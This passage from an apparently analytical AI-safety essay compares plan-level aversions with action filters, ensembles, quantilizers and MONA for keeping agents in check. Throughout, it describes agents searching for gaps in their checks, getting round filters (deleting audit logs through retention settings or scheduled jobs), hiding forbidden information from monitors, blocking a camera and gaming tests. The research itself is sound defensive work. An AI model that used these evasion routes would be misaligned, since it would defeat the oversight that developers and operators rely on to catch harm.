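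This is the purest form of aimed search, and it begins with the same self-examination that Ruthenis hoped would turn an aversion to spiders into an explicit rule. An agent that has worked out what its aversion responds to can use that knowledge to extend the aversion or to evade it, and the knowledge alone doesn't make either more likely.

### Two goals that stay balanced

Byrnes agreed that one desire can make an agent want to get rid of another that conflicts with it. An AI that wants to invent nanotechnology, for example, might modify itself to stop caring about honesty. But he didn't see why this should be inevitable, because in principle the conflict is symmetrical, and each desire makes the other harder to satisfy. Either desire could lose, depending on which is stronger or which came first.

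As proof that two competing desires can last, he offered an agent that maximises

log(A) + log(B)

where A and B are the amounts it achieves of two different things. Maximising this is the same as maximising A × B. Suppose the agent has ten hours and each hour produces one unit of either thing. Splitting the time equally gives 5 × 5 = 25, a nine-to-one split gives 9, and spending everything on A gives 0. If the agent removed its own desire for B, its future self would spend all ten hours on A. Judged by the agent's present goals, that is the worst possible result, so it keeps both desires.

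The way the desires combine matters. An agent that maximised 2A + B under the same conditions would spend all ten hours on A from the start, so it would lose nothing by deleting its desire for B and might save some effort.

Byrnes's formula shows that two goals can coexist in a stable agent, but it would be a poor description of a safe one. The balanced agent still cares about honesty but trades some of it away, whereas developers usually want an agent not to deceive people even when a lot of nanotechnology is at stake. If B measures how little the aversion responds, the agent can also raise B by choosing descriptions that weaken the response, so the formula gives it a reason to look for them. That would make the agent a partial version of evaluation-child. Such descriptions would not raise B if it measured how honest the agent really is, as predicted by its world model.

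### Whether honesty is harder to learn than nanotechnology

The other commenter thought the symmetry breaks down in training, because "invent nanotech" is a concrete goal, while "avoid deception" prohibits a huge and irregular category of behaviour. Developers who tried to train both would probably end up rewarding progress on nanotechnology and penalising thoughts that match a list of patterns. The AI would learn strategies for advancing nanotechnology but reflexes for avoiding deception. When it later reflected on what it wanted, it would be much more likely to keep the strategies than the reflexes.

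This argument rests on the number of possible categories. A category divides things into those that belong and those that don't, so *n* things allow 2^n categories, and 300 things allow about 10^90. No realistic set of examples can single out one of them unless the learner already strongly favours certain categories. The commenter doubted that deception is one of the favoured ones, because people can't define it precisely and it depends heavily on context.

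A third participant objected that this would rule out most of machine learning. Nobody can define poetry precisely either, but language models learned to write it. People also learn to avoid deception, and the human genome is too short to encode anything very unnatural. The reply was that developers never had to specify poetry, because models picked it up while learning to predict text, and that people still deceive each other regularly despite having helpful biases built in.

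The poetry example supports the optimists more than this reply suggests. A language model learns the concept of deception from text in the same way, before anyone trains it to be honest. Zhao and colleagues' experiments, in which models represented the harmfulness of requests they went on to accept, suggest that training often has a usable concept to work with. Training then only needs to attach the aversion to that concept, rather than find deception among 2^n possibilities.

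Training meant to make an AI averse to deception might instead make it averse to a neighbouring concept. Byrnes notes that developers can punish only the deception they detect, so they are also punishing the AI for getting caught. An agent that became averse to getting caught would have a good reason to study its overseers, and it would be using its intelligence against them.

Byrnes also came to accept part of the claimed asymmetry, for his own reason. He was the commenter who observed that when a harm is aversive, checking for it becomes aversive too, and he thought the same mechanism affects which desires an agent endorses. An agent that avoids thinking about a subject may never develop its reflex into a desire it understands and endorses. He therefore found it plausible that, other things being equal, rewards produce endorsed desires more readily than punishments do.

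### When to expect aimed search

The arguments on both sides depend on facts about the agent that training can change:

| | Aimed search is more likely if | Aimed search is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's goals** | It wants a high score, or has a strong goal that the aversion obstructs | It also wants to prevent the harm itself |
| **What training rewarded** | Getting past evaluators paid off | Getting past evaluators rarely came up or never paid off |
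| **Where the aversion applies** | Only to finished plans | Also to decisions about what to think next |

The table omits greater intelligence because its effect depends on these conditions. Aimed search and the self-protection that Turner describes both require an agent to predict what its aversion will miss, and more capable agents should be better at that. For example, a man who understands his own temper can use that knowledge to avoid the holiday home or to make the house his excuse.

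None of the participants based their arguments on experiments, and they mostly had future systems in mind. When Turner reread his post later, he thought its insight applied sometimes to people and "perhaps eventually" to language models trained or prompted to act as agents. The evidence from such models is still indirect. Howe and Carroll's models learned to reinterpret their principles after training rewarded answers that those principles forbade. This fits the second row of the table, but nothing indicates that the models had studied their own aversions.

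Researchers could test the question more directly by telling an agent about one of its gaps. They could give two groups of server agents a task in which deleting the audit logs would benefit them. Before the task, one group would read a true report that their aversion to destroying records responds weakly to changes in retention settings, and the other would read an equally long report on an unrelated subject. If Turner is right about the agents, the first group should change retention settings more cautiously than the second. If the aversion is only an obstacle to them, the first group should use retention settings to delete the logs more often than the second.

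An agent might take such a report as a hint about what the experimenters want, or as a warning that they are watching. Researchers could reduce this problem by letting the agent find the gap itself, for example in records of its earlier decisions, and by checking whether it mentions the gap to anyone.

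## Plan evaluation compared with a filter on actions

When a planner deliberately looks for ways past its constraints, gaming is less of a problem for an aversion that evaluates plans than for a filter on actions, provided the aversion also makes the planner unwilling to look. When harmful plans get through by blind selection instead, the aversion can easily be weaker than the filter, because the planner gives it many more chances to fail.

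| | Aversion that reads plans | Action filter |
|---|---|---|
| **What it reads** | A description of the plan and its predicted consequences | The command about to run |
| **Who produces the input** | The planner, which can choose any wording | The planner, but the command has to do the job |
| **How many candidates it sees** | Every plan the agent considers, under every description | Only what the agent tries to execute |
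| **Whether it can reject a plan to evade it** | Yes, if the planner represents the evasion and training covered it | No |
| **Whether it shares the planner's errors** | Yes, because it depends on the same world model | Less often, if people or a separate model produced it |

Many real checks fall between plan evaluation and a filter on actions. For example, the checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) act just before a command runs, but they also receive the agent's current plan.

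### What the aversion can do that a filter can't

A filter is part of the agent's environment, and a planner can treat it like any other obstacle. Once the server agent learns that delete commands fail in the log folder, it can look for commands that succeed there, such as one that schedules a job to delete the files. An aversion to circumventing restrictions can lead the agent to reject that plan, as long as it thinks of the job as a way around the filter.

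The aversion also acts earlier than a filter on actions. Suppose the server agent decides at ten o'clock to delete the logs and spends an hour and a half preparing, and the filter then blocks its command. The agent no longer has time to archive the logs before the billing run at midnight. The quickest remaining option is probably another way of deleting them, so the block comes when the agent has most to gain from a workaround. An aversion that rejected deletion at ten would have left enough time for archiving.

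Finally, the aversion can use the planner's predictions about distant consequences. A command that sets a retention period contains no information about an audit next spring, but the planner may know about the audit. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' booking tasks, the harmful action is usually just a click on a confirmation button.

### What the filter can do that an aversion can't

The filter checks the command itself, however the agent describes the deletion to itself. The agent can still choose a different command, such as one that overwrites the file or runs a script that deletes it. But the command has to work on the actual server, so the agent has far fewer alternatives than it would if it only had to find a new phrase.

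A blocked command also leaves a record. In *GuardianAgentBench*, an agent whose command fails the check receives feedback and may revise its plan and try again, up to a limit the developers set. After that, the system blocks the command permanently and alerts a person. Developers couldn't sensibly set a similar alarm for an aversion, because an agent that thinks of a harmful plan and rejects it is behaving as intended. They might not be able to count the rejections either, since an agent doesn't have to write down every plan it considers.

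A filter can also contain knowledge the planner lacks. If the server agent doesn't know that a certain file is an encryption key, its aversion won't respond to the idea of discarding it. An administrator who does know can add a rule that protects the file, even if the agent doesn't understand why the rule exists. This advantage shrinks if the company uses the same language model as both agent and filter, because the two will then tend to overlook the same things.

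### Twenty harmful plans

As a toy case, suppose an agent can generate 20 harmful plans that all have a higher task value than its best harmless plan. Suppose also that the aversion and the filter each miss 2% of the harmful inputs they receive, and that all errors are independent.

If the agent thinks of each plan under one description, the chance that the aversion misses at least one is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

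With five independent descriptions of each plan, the aversion has 100 chances to fail, and the figure rises to

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Suppose the agent has only the filter, and each plan can be executed in one way. If it tries the plans in turn until the filter allows one, the chance of harm is again 33%. This assumes it can keep trying after as many as 19 blocks. If it must use the harmless plan after the first block, the chance is 2%, and with three retries it is about 8%.

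A limit on retries no longer helps the filter against aimed search, because an agent that can work out which commands the filter misses will start with one of those. Even a perfect search fails if the filter catches every possible execution, which has a 67% chance of happening when there are only 20. But an agent can usually carry out a plan in more than one way. If each of the 20 plans can be executed in ten independent ways, the chance that the filter misses at least one of the 200 executions is 98%.

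An aversion is just as vulnerable if the planner is free to search for its gaps. But suppose it stops the planner from starting such a search 90% of the time, and that any search it fails to stop succeeds. The planner otherwise falls back on blind selection, so with one description of each plan the chance of harm is

0.9 × 33% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 40%

With five descriptions, the same calculation gives 88%.

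| | Blind selection | Aimed search |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter, no retries** | 2% | Nearly certain |
| **Filter, all 20 plans tried** | 33% | Nearly certain |
| **Aversion, one description each** | 33% | 40% |
| **Aversion, five descriptions each** | 87% | 88% |

The "nearly certain" entries assume that the agent has many ways to execute its plans, and the last two figures in the right-hand column assume that the aversion stops nine searches in ten.

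Under blind selection, which check works better depends on how many independent chances each has to fail. If the five descriptions of a plan always pass or fail together, the aversion's figure falls back to 33%. The filter's figure rises to 87% if the agent can try five executions of every plan. Under aimed search, the comparison depends on whether the aversion makes the planner reluctant to search. But that reluctance gives little protection if the agent considers many dissimilar descriptions, since it will probably come across one that the aversion misses without looking for it.

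The example also assumes that both checks are equally accurate, which favours the filter if plans are easier to judge than actions. With five descriptions of each plan, the aversion would need a miss rate of about 0.4%, a fifth of the filter's, to bring the chance of harm back down to 33%.

### Do whole plans make harm easier to recognise?

The cleanest way to compare plan evaluation with a filter on actions would be to give one judge the same plans twice, once whole and once one action at a time, and to include harmless plans to measure false alarms. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran part of this experiment in *AgentHazard*. They wrote 2,653 tasks in which ordinary-looking steps add up to something harmful, such as stealing data. They gave the steps to four guard models, small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

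The guard models flagged between 0.9% and 4.1% of the tasks when they saw only the first step, and between 15% and 27% when they saw all the steps together. This is a large relative improvement, but even the best model still missed 73% of the harmful tasks, compared with 96% from the first step. The experiment also overstates the advantage of the longer input, because a real filter would check every step and not just the first. And since every task was harmful, the experiment doesn't show whether the models would also flag more harmless plans when given more text.

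Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tested a range of judges on both complete records of what an agent did and single actions it was about to take. For a single action, the judge received the user's request, the available tools and everything the agent had done so far. The average accuracies of four of the judges were:

| Judge | Complete records | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
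| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |

The models didn't consistently score higher on complete records. TS-Guard, designed to assess individual actions, did better on those, while AgentDoG did much better on complete records. But the two columns come from different sets of test cases, and the choice of cases can affect scores more than the format does. GPT-5.4 scored 93.9% on one of the two sets of single actions and 68.8% on the other, a far larger gap than the one between its averages in the two columns. A complete record also includes what happened after each action, whereas an aversion can only respond to the planner's prediction of what will happen.

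*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on both judging actions and making plans. The models classified 1,000 household actions, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot, as safe or unsafe. They also wrote plans for 243 chores in homes with an average of 12 hazards each. Qwen3-32B judged 92.6% of the actions correctly, but only about 51% of its plans avoided every hazard, even with safety guidelines and examples. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, but at best 85% of its plans were safe and 78% were both safe and successful.

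The lower score for plans doesn't by itself mean that planning weakened the models' judgment about safety, because one hazard is enough to make a plan unsafe, and small error rates add up. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions. If it had to deal with 12 hazards independently at that rate, it would avoid all of them only 36% of the time, and its actual result was better than this. The calculation is rough, because a plan needn't encounter every hazard in the home.

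Farag and colleagues also had the models review their own plans for hazards and revise them before execution, which is close to what a plan evaluator does. This raised the share of safe plans from 61% to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 79% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro, eliminating roughly a quarter of the unsafe plans for both. GPT-5-mini's plans also became safer, but more of them failed at the chore, and the share that were both safe and successful fell from 53% to 48%. The gains may be modest because a model tends to overlook the same hazards when it reviews a plan as when it writes one, though the study didn't test this explanation against others.

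### Harm from steps the agent leaves out

Some harm comes from an action the agent should have taken and didn't, which gives a filter nothing to block. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup service. The option worked, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login stayed usable for too long.

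Such omissions were common in their tests. Of the runs in which an agent using GLM-5.3 produced working code, 57% left out a necessary safety step and 30% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. Another AI model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A judge that reads the whole plan should be better at catching omissions than a filter on actions, because it can compare the plan with what the task requires. But the best of 14 existing models found only 49% of the missing steps in a set of agent records that human experts had checked. Omissions are harder still for a learned aversion to catch, because the planner doesn't represent a missing step unless it predicts what will happen without that step.

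### Checks that use forecasts

A system can also forecast an action's consequences and use the forecast to decide whether to allow the action. *SafePred* (2026) proposes such a check and reports that it detects long-term risks better than checks that only react to the current action, but that it is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its safety policy.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined where the benefit of such checks comes from. They tested agents built on four language models in office workflows and simulated household tasks. Before each action, the model that drove the agent also predicted the action's consequences. If it predicted a violation, the system blocked the action, and the agent had to revise and resubmit it.

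In the office workflows, this raised all four agents' scores for staying within their permissions by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three of them completed less of their work. In the household tasks, the share completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for one agent and fell for the other three. In separate tests on recorded runs, several models became much worse at identifying risks beyond the next action. This weakens the case for aversions, because predicting distant harm is supposed to be one of their main advantages.

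The researchers then replaced the forecasts with misleading ones. For the agent based on Qwen3.5-27B, substituting irrelevant text for the real forecast raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts raised the safety score further, to 90, but cut task completion to 14. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break rules, so a higher safety score doesn't show that the forecasts helped it choose better plans.

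Accurate forecasts of the next step didn't solve the problem either. When the system ran each action in an isolated copy of the environment to see its effects, the safety score was about the same as with ordinary forecasts. The remaining violations came later in the task. The trade-off between safety and task completion also remained when a different model made the forecasts, so errors shared by the planner and predictor can't be the whole explanation.

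### When the verdict doesn't control the choice

A filter automatically stops any command it blocks. An aversion can only lower a plan's score, and it may be weak even if the model judges the plan unacceptable.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap in three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Each scenario was presented in two ways. In one, the model said whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked under the stated policy. In the other, it chose among several actions, including the prohibited one. In some scenarios, the models correctly answered "block" and still preferred the prohibited action.

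The models still had the relevant information when they chose an action. A simple classifier trained on their internal states during the judgment could also distinguish safe from unsafe cases during the choice. But when the researchers altered those states to push the judgment towards "block", the choice hardly changed. The effect on the models' preferences was 1.0% to 3.6% as large as the effect of altering the states that directly controlled the choice.

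Earlier work found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately when answering requests, and this result extends that finding to choices between actions. The researchers measured how likely the models were to produce each action but didn't let them carry any out, so the results don't show how often an agent would take the harmful action. In one model, the choice did shift strongly when the alteration switched the written verdict between "allow" and "block". A written verdict may therefore influence the model's next choice even if the strength of the underlying judgment doesn't.

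To compare an aversion with a filter, developers therefore have to offer the agent a plan alongside a harmless alternative and record which one it chooses. They can't rely on asking the agent what it thinks of the plan.

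## Designs that reduce the pressure on the evaluator

Besides trying to make an evaluator more accurate, developers can make its mistakes matter less. They can have it score each plan in several forms, or limit how hard the planner searches and what training rewards the planner for finding. Most of these designs block only one or two of the routes past an aversion.

### Keeping the worst of several verdicts

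A planner normally needs to find only one description of a harmful plan that doesn't trigger the aversion. If the evaluator scores every plan under several descriptions and keeps the worst score, the plan has to pass under all of them.

Suppose the aversion misses a harmful plan with probability *q* under each of *m* descriptions, and its errors are independent. The plan then passes with probability q^m. But if the aversion also wrongly rejects a harmless plan with probability *f* under each description, it rejects that plan with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. With q = 1% and f = 2%, the results are:

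| Descriptions per plan | One harmful plan passes | At least one of 300 harmful plans passes | A harmless plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 10 | Almost never | Almost never | 18% |

Most of the gain comes from the second description, while each further one adds nearly two points of false alarms.

Shared errors remove much of this gain. Suppose half of the aversion's misses are plans it misses under every description, perhaps because its concept of data doesn't include encryption keys. Extra descriptions then can't bring the miss rate below 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of 300 harmful plans passes is still about 78%.

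The planner also shouldn't choose the descriptions, because they could all be euphemisms. Developers could instead require answers to fixed questions, such as "Which files will be unreadable tomorrow?" A plan to set the retention period to zero days would then come with a list of the records that would be lost, as long as whoever answers knows what the setting does.

Averaging a plan's scores across several descriptions is less protective than using the worst score. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a reward model called PIRA that averages its scores over several evaluation instructions, which reduces random variation. But suppose the server agent describes deleting the logs in five ways. Four descriptions sound harmless and score 9 each, while the fifth is plain and scores −5. The average is 6.2, so deletion beats archiving, which scores 6. If the evaluator used the worst score instead, deletion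 would score −5 and lose to archiving by 11.

### The worst plan that an abstraction permits

An abstract plan such as "free 200 gigabytes" covers many concrete plans, and some of them are harmful. In 2007, the computer scientists Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe worked out how a planner can reason about an abstract plan before it fills in the details. They describe the plan by the set of states that at least one concrete version of it could reach. This set is often hard to compute exactly, so they approximate it from both sides:

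- The *optimistic* set contains every state the plan could reach, and perhaps some that it couldn't.
- The *pessimistic* set contains only states the plan could reach, but perhaps not all of them.

If the optimistic set contains no goal state, every version of the plan fails and the planner can drop it. If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, some version succeeds, and the planner can commit to the abstract plan and work out the details later.

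This reasoning assumes that the planner will choose whichever version suits it best. That is reasonable when the question is whether it can reach its goal, but the version that suits the task best may also be the harmful one. An evaluator concerned with harm should therefore score the worst version. If h is the harm in a state, the two sets put limits on it:

highest h in the pessimistic set ≤ worst harm the plan permits ≤ highest h in the optimistic set

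The evaluator can accept the plan if the upper limit is low and reject it if the lower limit is high. Otherwise it can ask the planner for more detail.

The plan "Free 200 gigabytes" permits deleting the audit logs, so its worst harm is 15. Adding "by moving files to the archive server" rules out that deletion. An orchestrator's instruction to a subagent is also an abstract plan, so the same test would catch instructions that are dangerously vague.

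In the earlier example, scoring a whole class of plans by its worst member made the agent stop running experiments. It can avoid this by splitting a rejected plan. "Get the result" becomes "get the result and tell the operator", which scores 9, and "get the result and keep quiet", which scores −5.

The limits apply only to harms that the planner's states represent. If a state tracks only free gigabytes, its worst case doesn't include lost records. Almost any plan can also lead to something terrible if the agent carries it out badly enough. For example, an agent following the plan "drive to the shop" could run someone over. Developers would have to exclude from the worst case any versions of a plan that the agent would never choose, which requires predicting its behaviour. Marthi and his colleagues designed their bounds to make planning more efficient, so their results don't show how well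 the bounds would limit harm.

### Pessimistic ensembles

Developers can also vary the evaluator instead of the description. An *ensemble* is a group of evaluators that score the same plan, and a *pessimistic* ensemble gives the plan less than the average score when its members disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several existing rules for combining scores from one formula:

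r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here r is one evaluator's score, E is the average over evaluators, and β is a positive number that sets how cautious the ensemble is. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If four evaluators score deleting the logs at 9 and a fifth scores it at −5, the average is again 6.2, while a β of 5 gives about 2.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's average is close to the true reward on the answers a model usually gives, improvements measured by the ensemble carry over to the true reward. Whether the average gets that close depends on how far the evaluators share their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this. If *J* evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

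J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth 1.7, and adding more never brings the total above two. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5.

They also prove that comparing the evaluators' scores with each other can't reveal a shared error. If every evaluator overrates retention changes by 3 points, the scores are the same as they would be if those changes really were 3 points better.

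Afrin and Shihab then had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and used up to five reward models to choose among them. On the 120 problems kept for testing, all five together chose correct answers an average of 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and overrated their choices by less. Pessimism, which here meant choosing by the lowest score instead of the average, added little. It gave a correct answer to about 11% of the test problems, compared with 10% for the average, a difference well within the margin of error. But only 41% of the problems had any correct answer to choose, so this was a weak test.

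*From Curiosity to Caution* uses a different kind of pessimism, based on random network distillation. One network learns to predict another's output on familiar data. A large prediction error suggests that an input is unfamiliar, so the method lowers that input's score. The paper proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n sampling, but only for a simplified setting.

Marking down plans with unfamiliar descriptions might help a learned aversion handle formats that training rarely covered, such as the graph in Soares's laboratory. It wouldn't help with a common euphemism, and it would also penalize harmless new ideas. Caution learned at one stage of training also may not last. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when reasoning models later learned from new attempts.

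### Sampling from a trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits the search itself. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option. MIRI's 2015 announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

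A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that its developers trust, such as the plans careful people would propose. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random from these, in proportion to how common each plan was originally. This makes any given plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any kind of cost, therefore,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

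Suppose a disaster counts as 1 unit of harm and careful people cause a disaster in one of every 1,000 decisions, so the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001. With q = 1%, the bound on the quantilizer's expected harm is 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, or at most one disaster in ten decisions. The quantilizer reaches this bound if all the disastrous plans score in the top 1%, because they then make up a tenth of the plans it picks from.

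The bound doesn't depend on the aversion recognising anything, so it holds even if wording or abstraction causes the aversion to miss a plan. However, a 10% risk is hardly safe. Raising q to 10% lowers the limit to 1%, but makes the agent much less selective about how well its plans work.

Quantilizing each step of a plan separately weakens the protection. If an agent quantilizes two steps separately with q = 1%, a harmful combination can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as in the trusted distribution, compared with at most 100 times if the agent quantilizes complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to problems with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

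In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned points for leaning forwards. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over.

In all three games, the quantilizers came closer to the intended goal than the agents that maximised the score. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and in the other two the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were also approximations learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so Taylor's guarantee didn't strictly apply to them.

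Carey also worked out that the method gives the best guarantee when there is a limit to how far the score can underrate plans, even if it overrates some badly. A score that overlooks harm meets this condition. Finding a trustworthy distribution of plans is harder. If developers built the distribution from the proposals of a server agent that had learned to finish tasks by any means, setting the retention period to zero might already be the most common proposal.

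Turner separates soft optimization, the general name for limiting how hard an agent maximises, from the question of what the agent wants. A reader suggested that a grader-optimizer is simply an agent that searches very hard for the best score, and that Turner's preferred agent is a softer optimiser. Turner answered that what matters is whether the agent is after the score itself, and that an agent can achieve its goals well without coming close to perfect maximisation. On that view, limiting the search gives a grader-optimizer fewer chances to fool its grader but doesn't remove its reason to try.

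### Approval for each step

Quantilizers limit how a planner searches, but training is also a search, and it can teach an agent to chain steps that look innocent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method to prevent this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it led to.

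MONA stops training from reinforcing sequences of steps whose value the overseer can't see, but training can still reinforce harmful sequences that look useful. Suppose the server agent that moves old folders to a temporary directory and later empties it gets a reward of −1 for the first step, because of the time it takes, and 10 for the second. Ordinary training credits the first step with −1 + 10 = 9 and so strengthens it. MONA instead adds the overseer's approval to the first step's own reward. If the overseer sees no point in moving the audit logs and gives an approval of 0, the total is −1 and training weakens the step. If the overseer mistakes the step for useful tidying and gives an approval of 3, the total is 2 and training strengthens it.

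Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first two:

- **Programming.** The agent wrote tests for a problem, then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that didn't solve the problem. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
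- **Loan decisions.** The agent had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and described the same teacher's finances more doubtfully when she was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA agent did about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
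- **A camera in a grid world.** The agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

The loan result is also a case of redescription, since training taught the agent to carry forbidden information in wording that the monitor accepted.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the agent made the decision, and the copy's success determined how much approval the agent being trained received. That agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

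The method doesn't help with harm that takes a single step, such as code that returns the answers the tests expect. It only removes a reward that training would otherwise provide, so an agent that already has a harmful goal may still chain steps to reach it. It will also usually miss good strategies that its overseer can't understand, as a Go player would have missed AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. The researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems still posed limited risks.

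*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested whether the method still works with a learned overseer. Heath first confirmed from the original team's published data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and the MONA agent in none. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. With the best of these, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original, so they had probably not learned enough to succeed or to cheat.

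### Training the evaluator on the planner's own proposals

Ordinary test plans rarely include the ones a planner will find, so developers can run the planner, collect the harmful plans that get past its aversion, and train the aversion to reject them. This *adversarial training* addresses redescription, abstraction and division to the extent that the planner uses them during training.

The researchers who trained the robot planner RP1 did something similar when they corrected its world models. Their task was easier than that of developers looking for harm, because a cube that stays on the table is an obvious failure and harm can be harder to recognise.

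Suppose a planner can produce 2,000 harmful plans and its aversion fails to reject 40 of them. The developers review the accepted plans, including all 40, but recognise only 36 as harmful. After retraining, the aversion rejects those 36, and the true miss rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. But the developers now measure a miss rate of zero, because the four remaining plans look harmless to them. A planner with a strong enough incentive will choose one of those four.

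The risk grows if training also rewards the planner for passing the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending ransomware, until a scanner detects the malicious code. If developers penalise the agent in training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

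Their loan experiment only partly supports this warning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training. So an agent can learn to break a rule in a way the monitor misses, but the monitor's penalty didn't cause this behavior in this run.

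Developers can lower the risk by keeping the planner fixed while they train the evaluator, and by testing with a second evaluator that never influences training. Keeping the planner fixed is hard when the aversion is part of the same network, because training one also changes the other.

### Writing the constraint down

Ruthenis hoped that a mature agent would turn its aversion to spiders into an explicit rule and check every plan against it. Developers can instead supply such a rule and require the planner to state whether the complete plan breaks it. The check then doesn't depend on the plan bringing the harm to mind.

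A rule should describe outcomes. "Don't delete files" doesn't clearly cover changing a retention setting or discarding an encryption key, though either can make records unreadable. "Every record on this list must still be readable tomorrow" covers both, as well as a deletion that the agent divides among five subagents. But someone has to write the list, and a rule about records doesn't cover harms that nobody thought of.

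Explicit rules worked well in Sun and colleagues' office episodes, and in the airline test once the policy stated its purpose. They were less reliable for Howe and Carroll's models, because training rewarded answers the rules forbade.

An agent can also misread an explicit rule in a way that suits its plan, as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes did. Developers can make this harder by having a separate model, with nothing to gain from the plan, decide whether it meets the rule. The system then has to refuse any plan that fails this check, because models can give the verdict "block" and still choose the blocked action.

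### A second check with different errors

An action filter can catch plans that the aversion missed, but only if the filter doesn't miss them too. Suppose each check misses a fraction *q* of harmful plans, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Both checks miss a plan with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two checks each miss 2% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, 0.04% of harmful plans, or one in 2,500, will get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 1% will, so the second check only halves the risk. If both checks miss the same plans, the second adds nothing.

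Developers should therefore consider both a second check's accuracy and how its errors differ from those of the learned aversion. A check that runs the command on a copy of the server and counts the remaining records may detect only one kind of harm, but it is less likely to share the aversion's errors than a filter built on the agent's own language model.

Developers need an independent measure of which plans are harmful to find out how often two checks make the same mistakes, because the checks' own verdicts can't reveal a shared mistake. Learned measures may not be reliable enough. Afrin and Shihab kept two reward models out of their ensembles for this purpose, and found that the two agreed moderately on maths problems, with a correlation of 0.42, but had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Developers can verify directly whether the audit logs still exist, but they have no comparable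 test for whether a message misled an operator.
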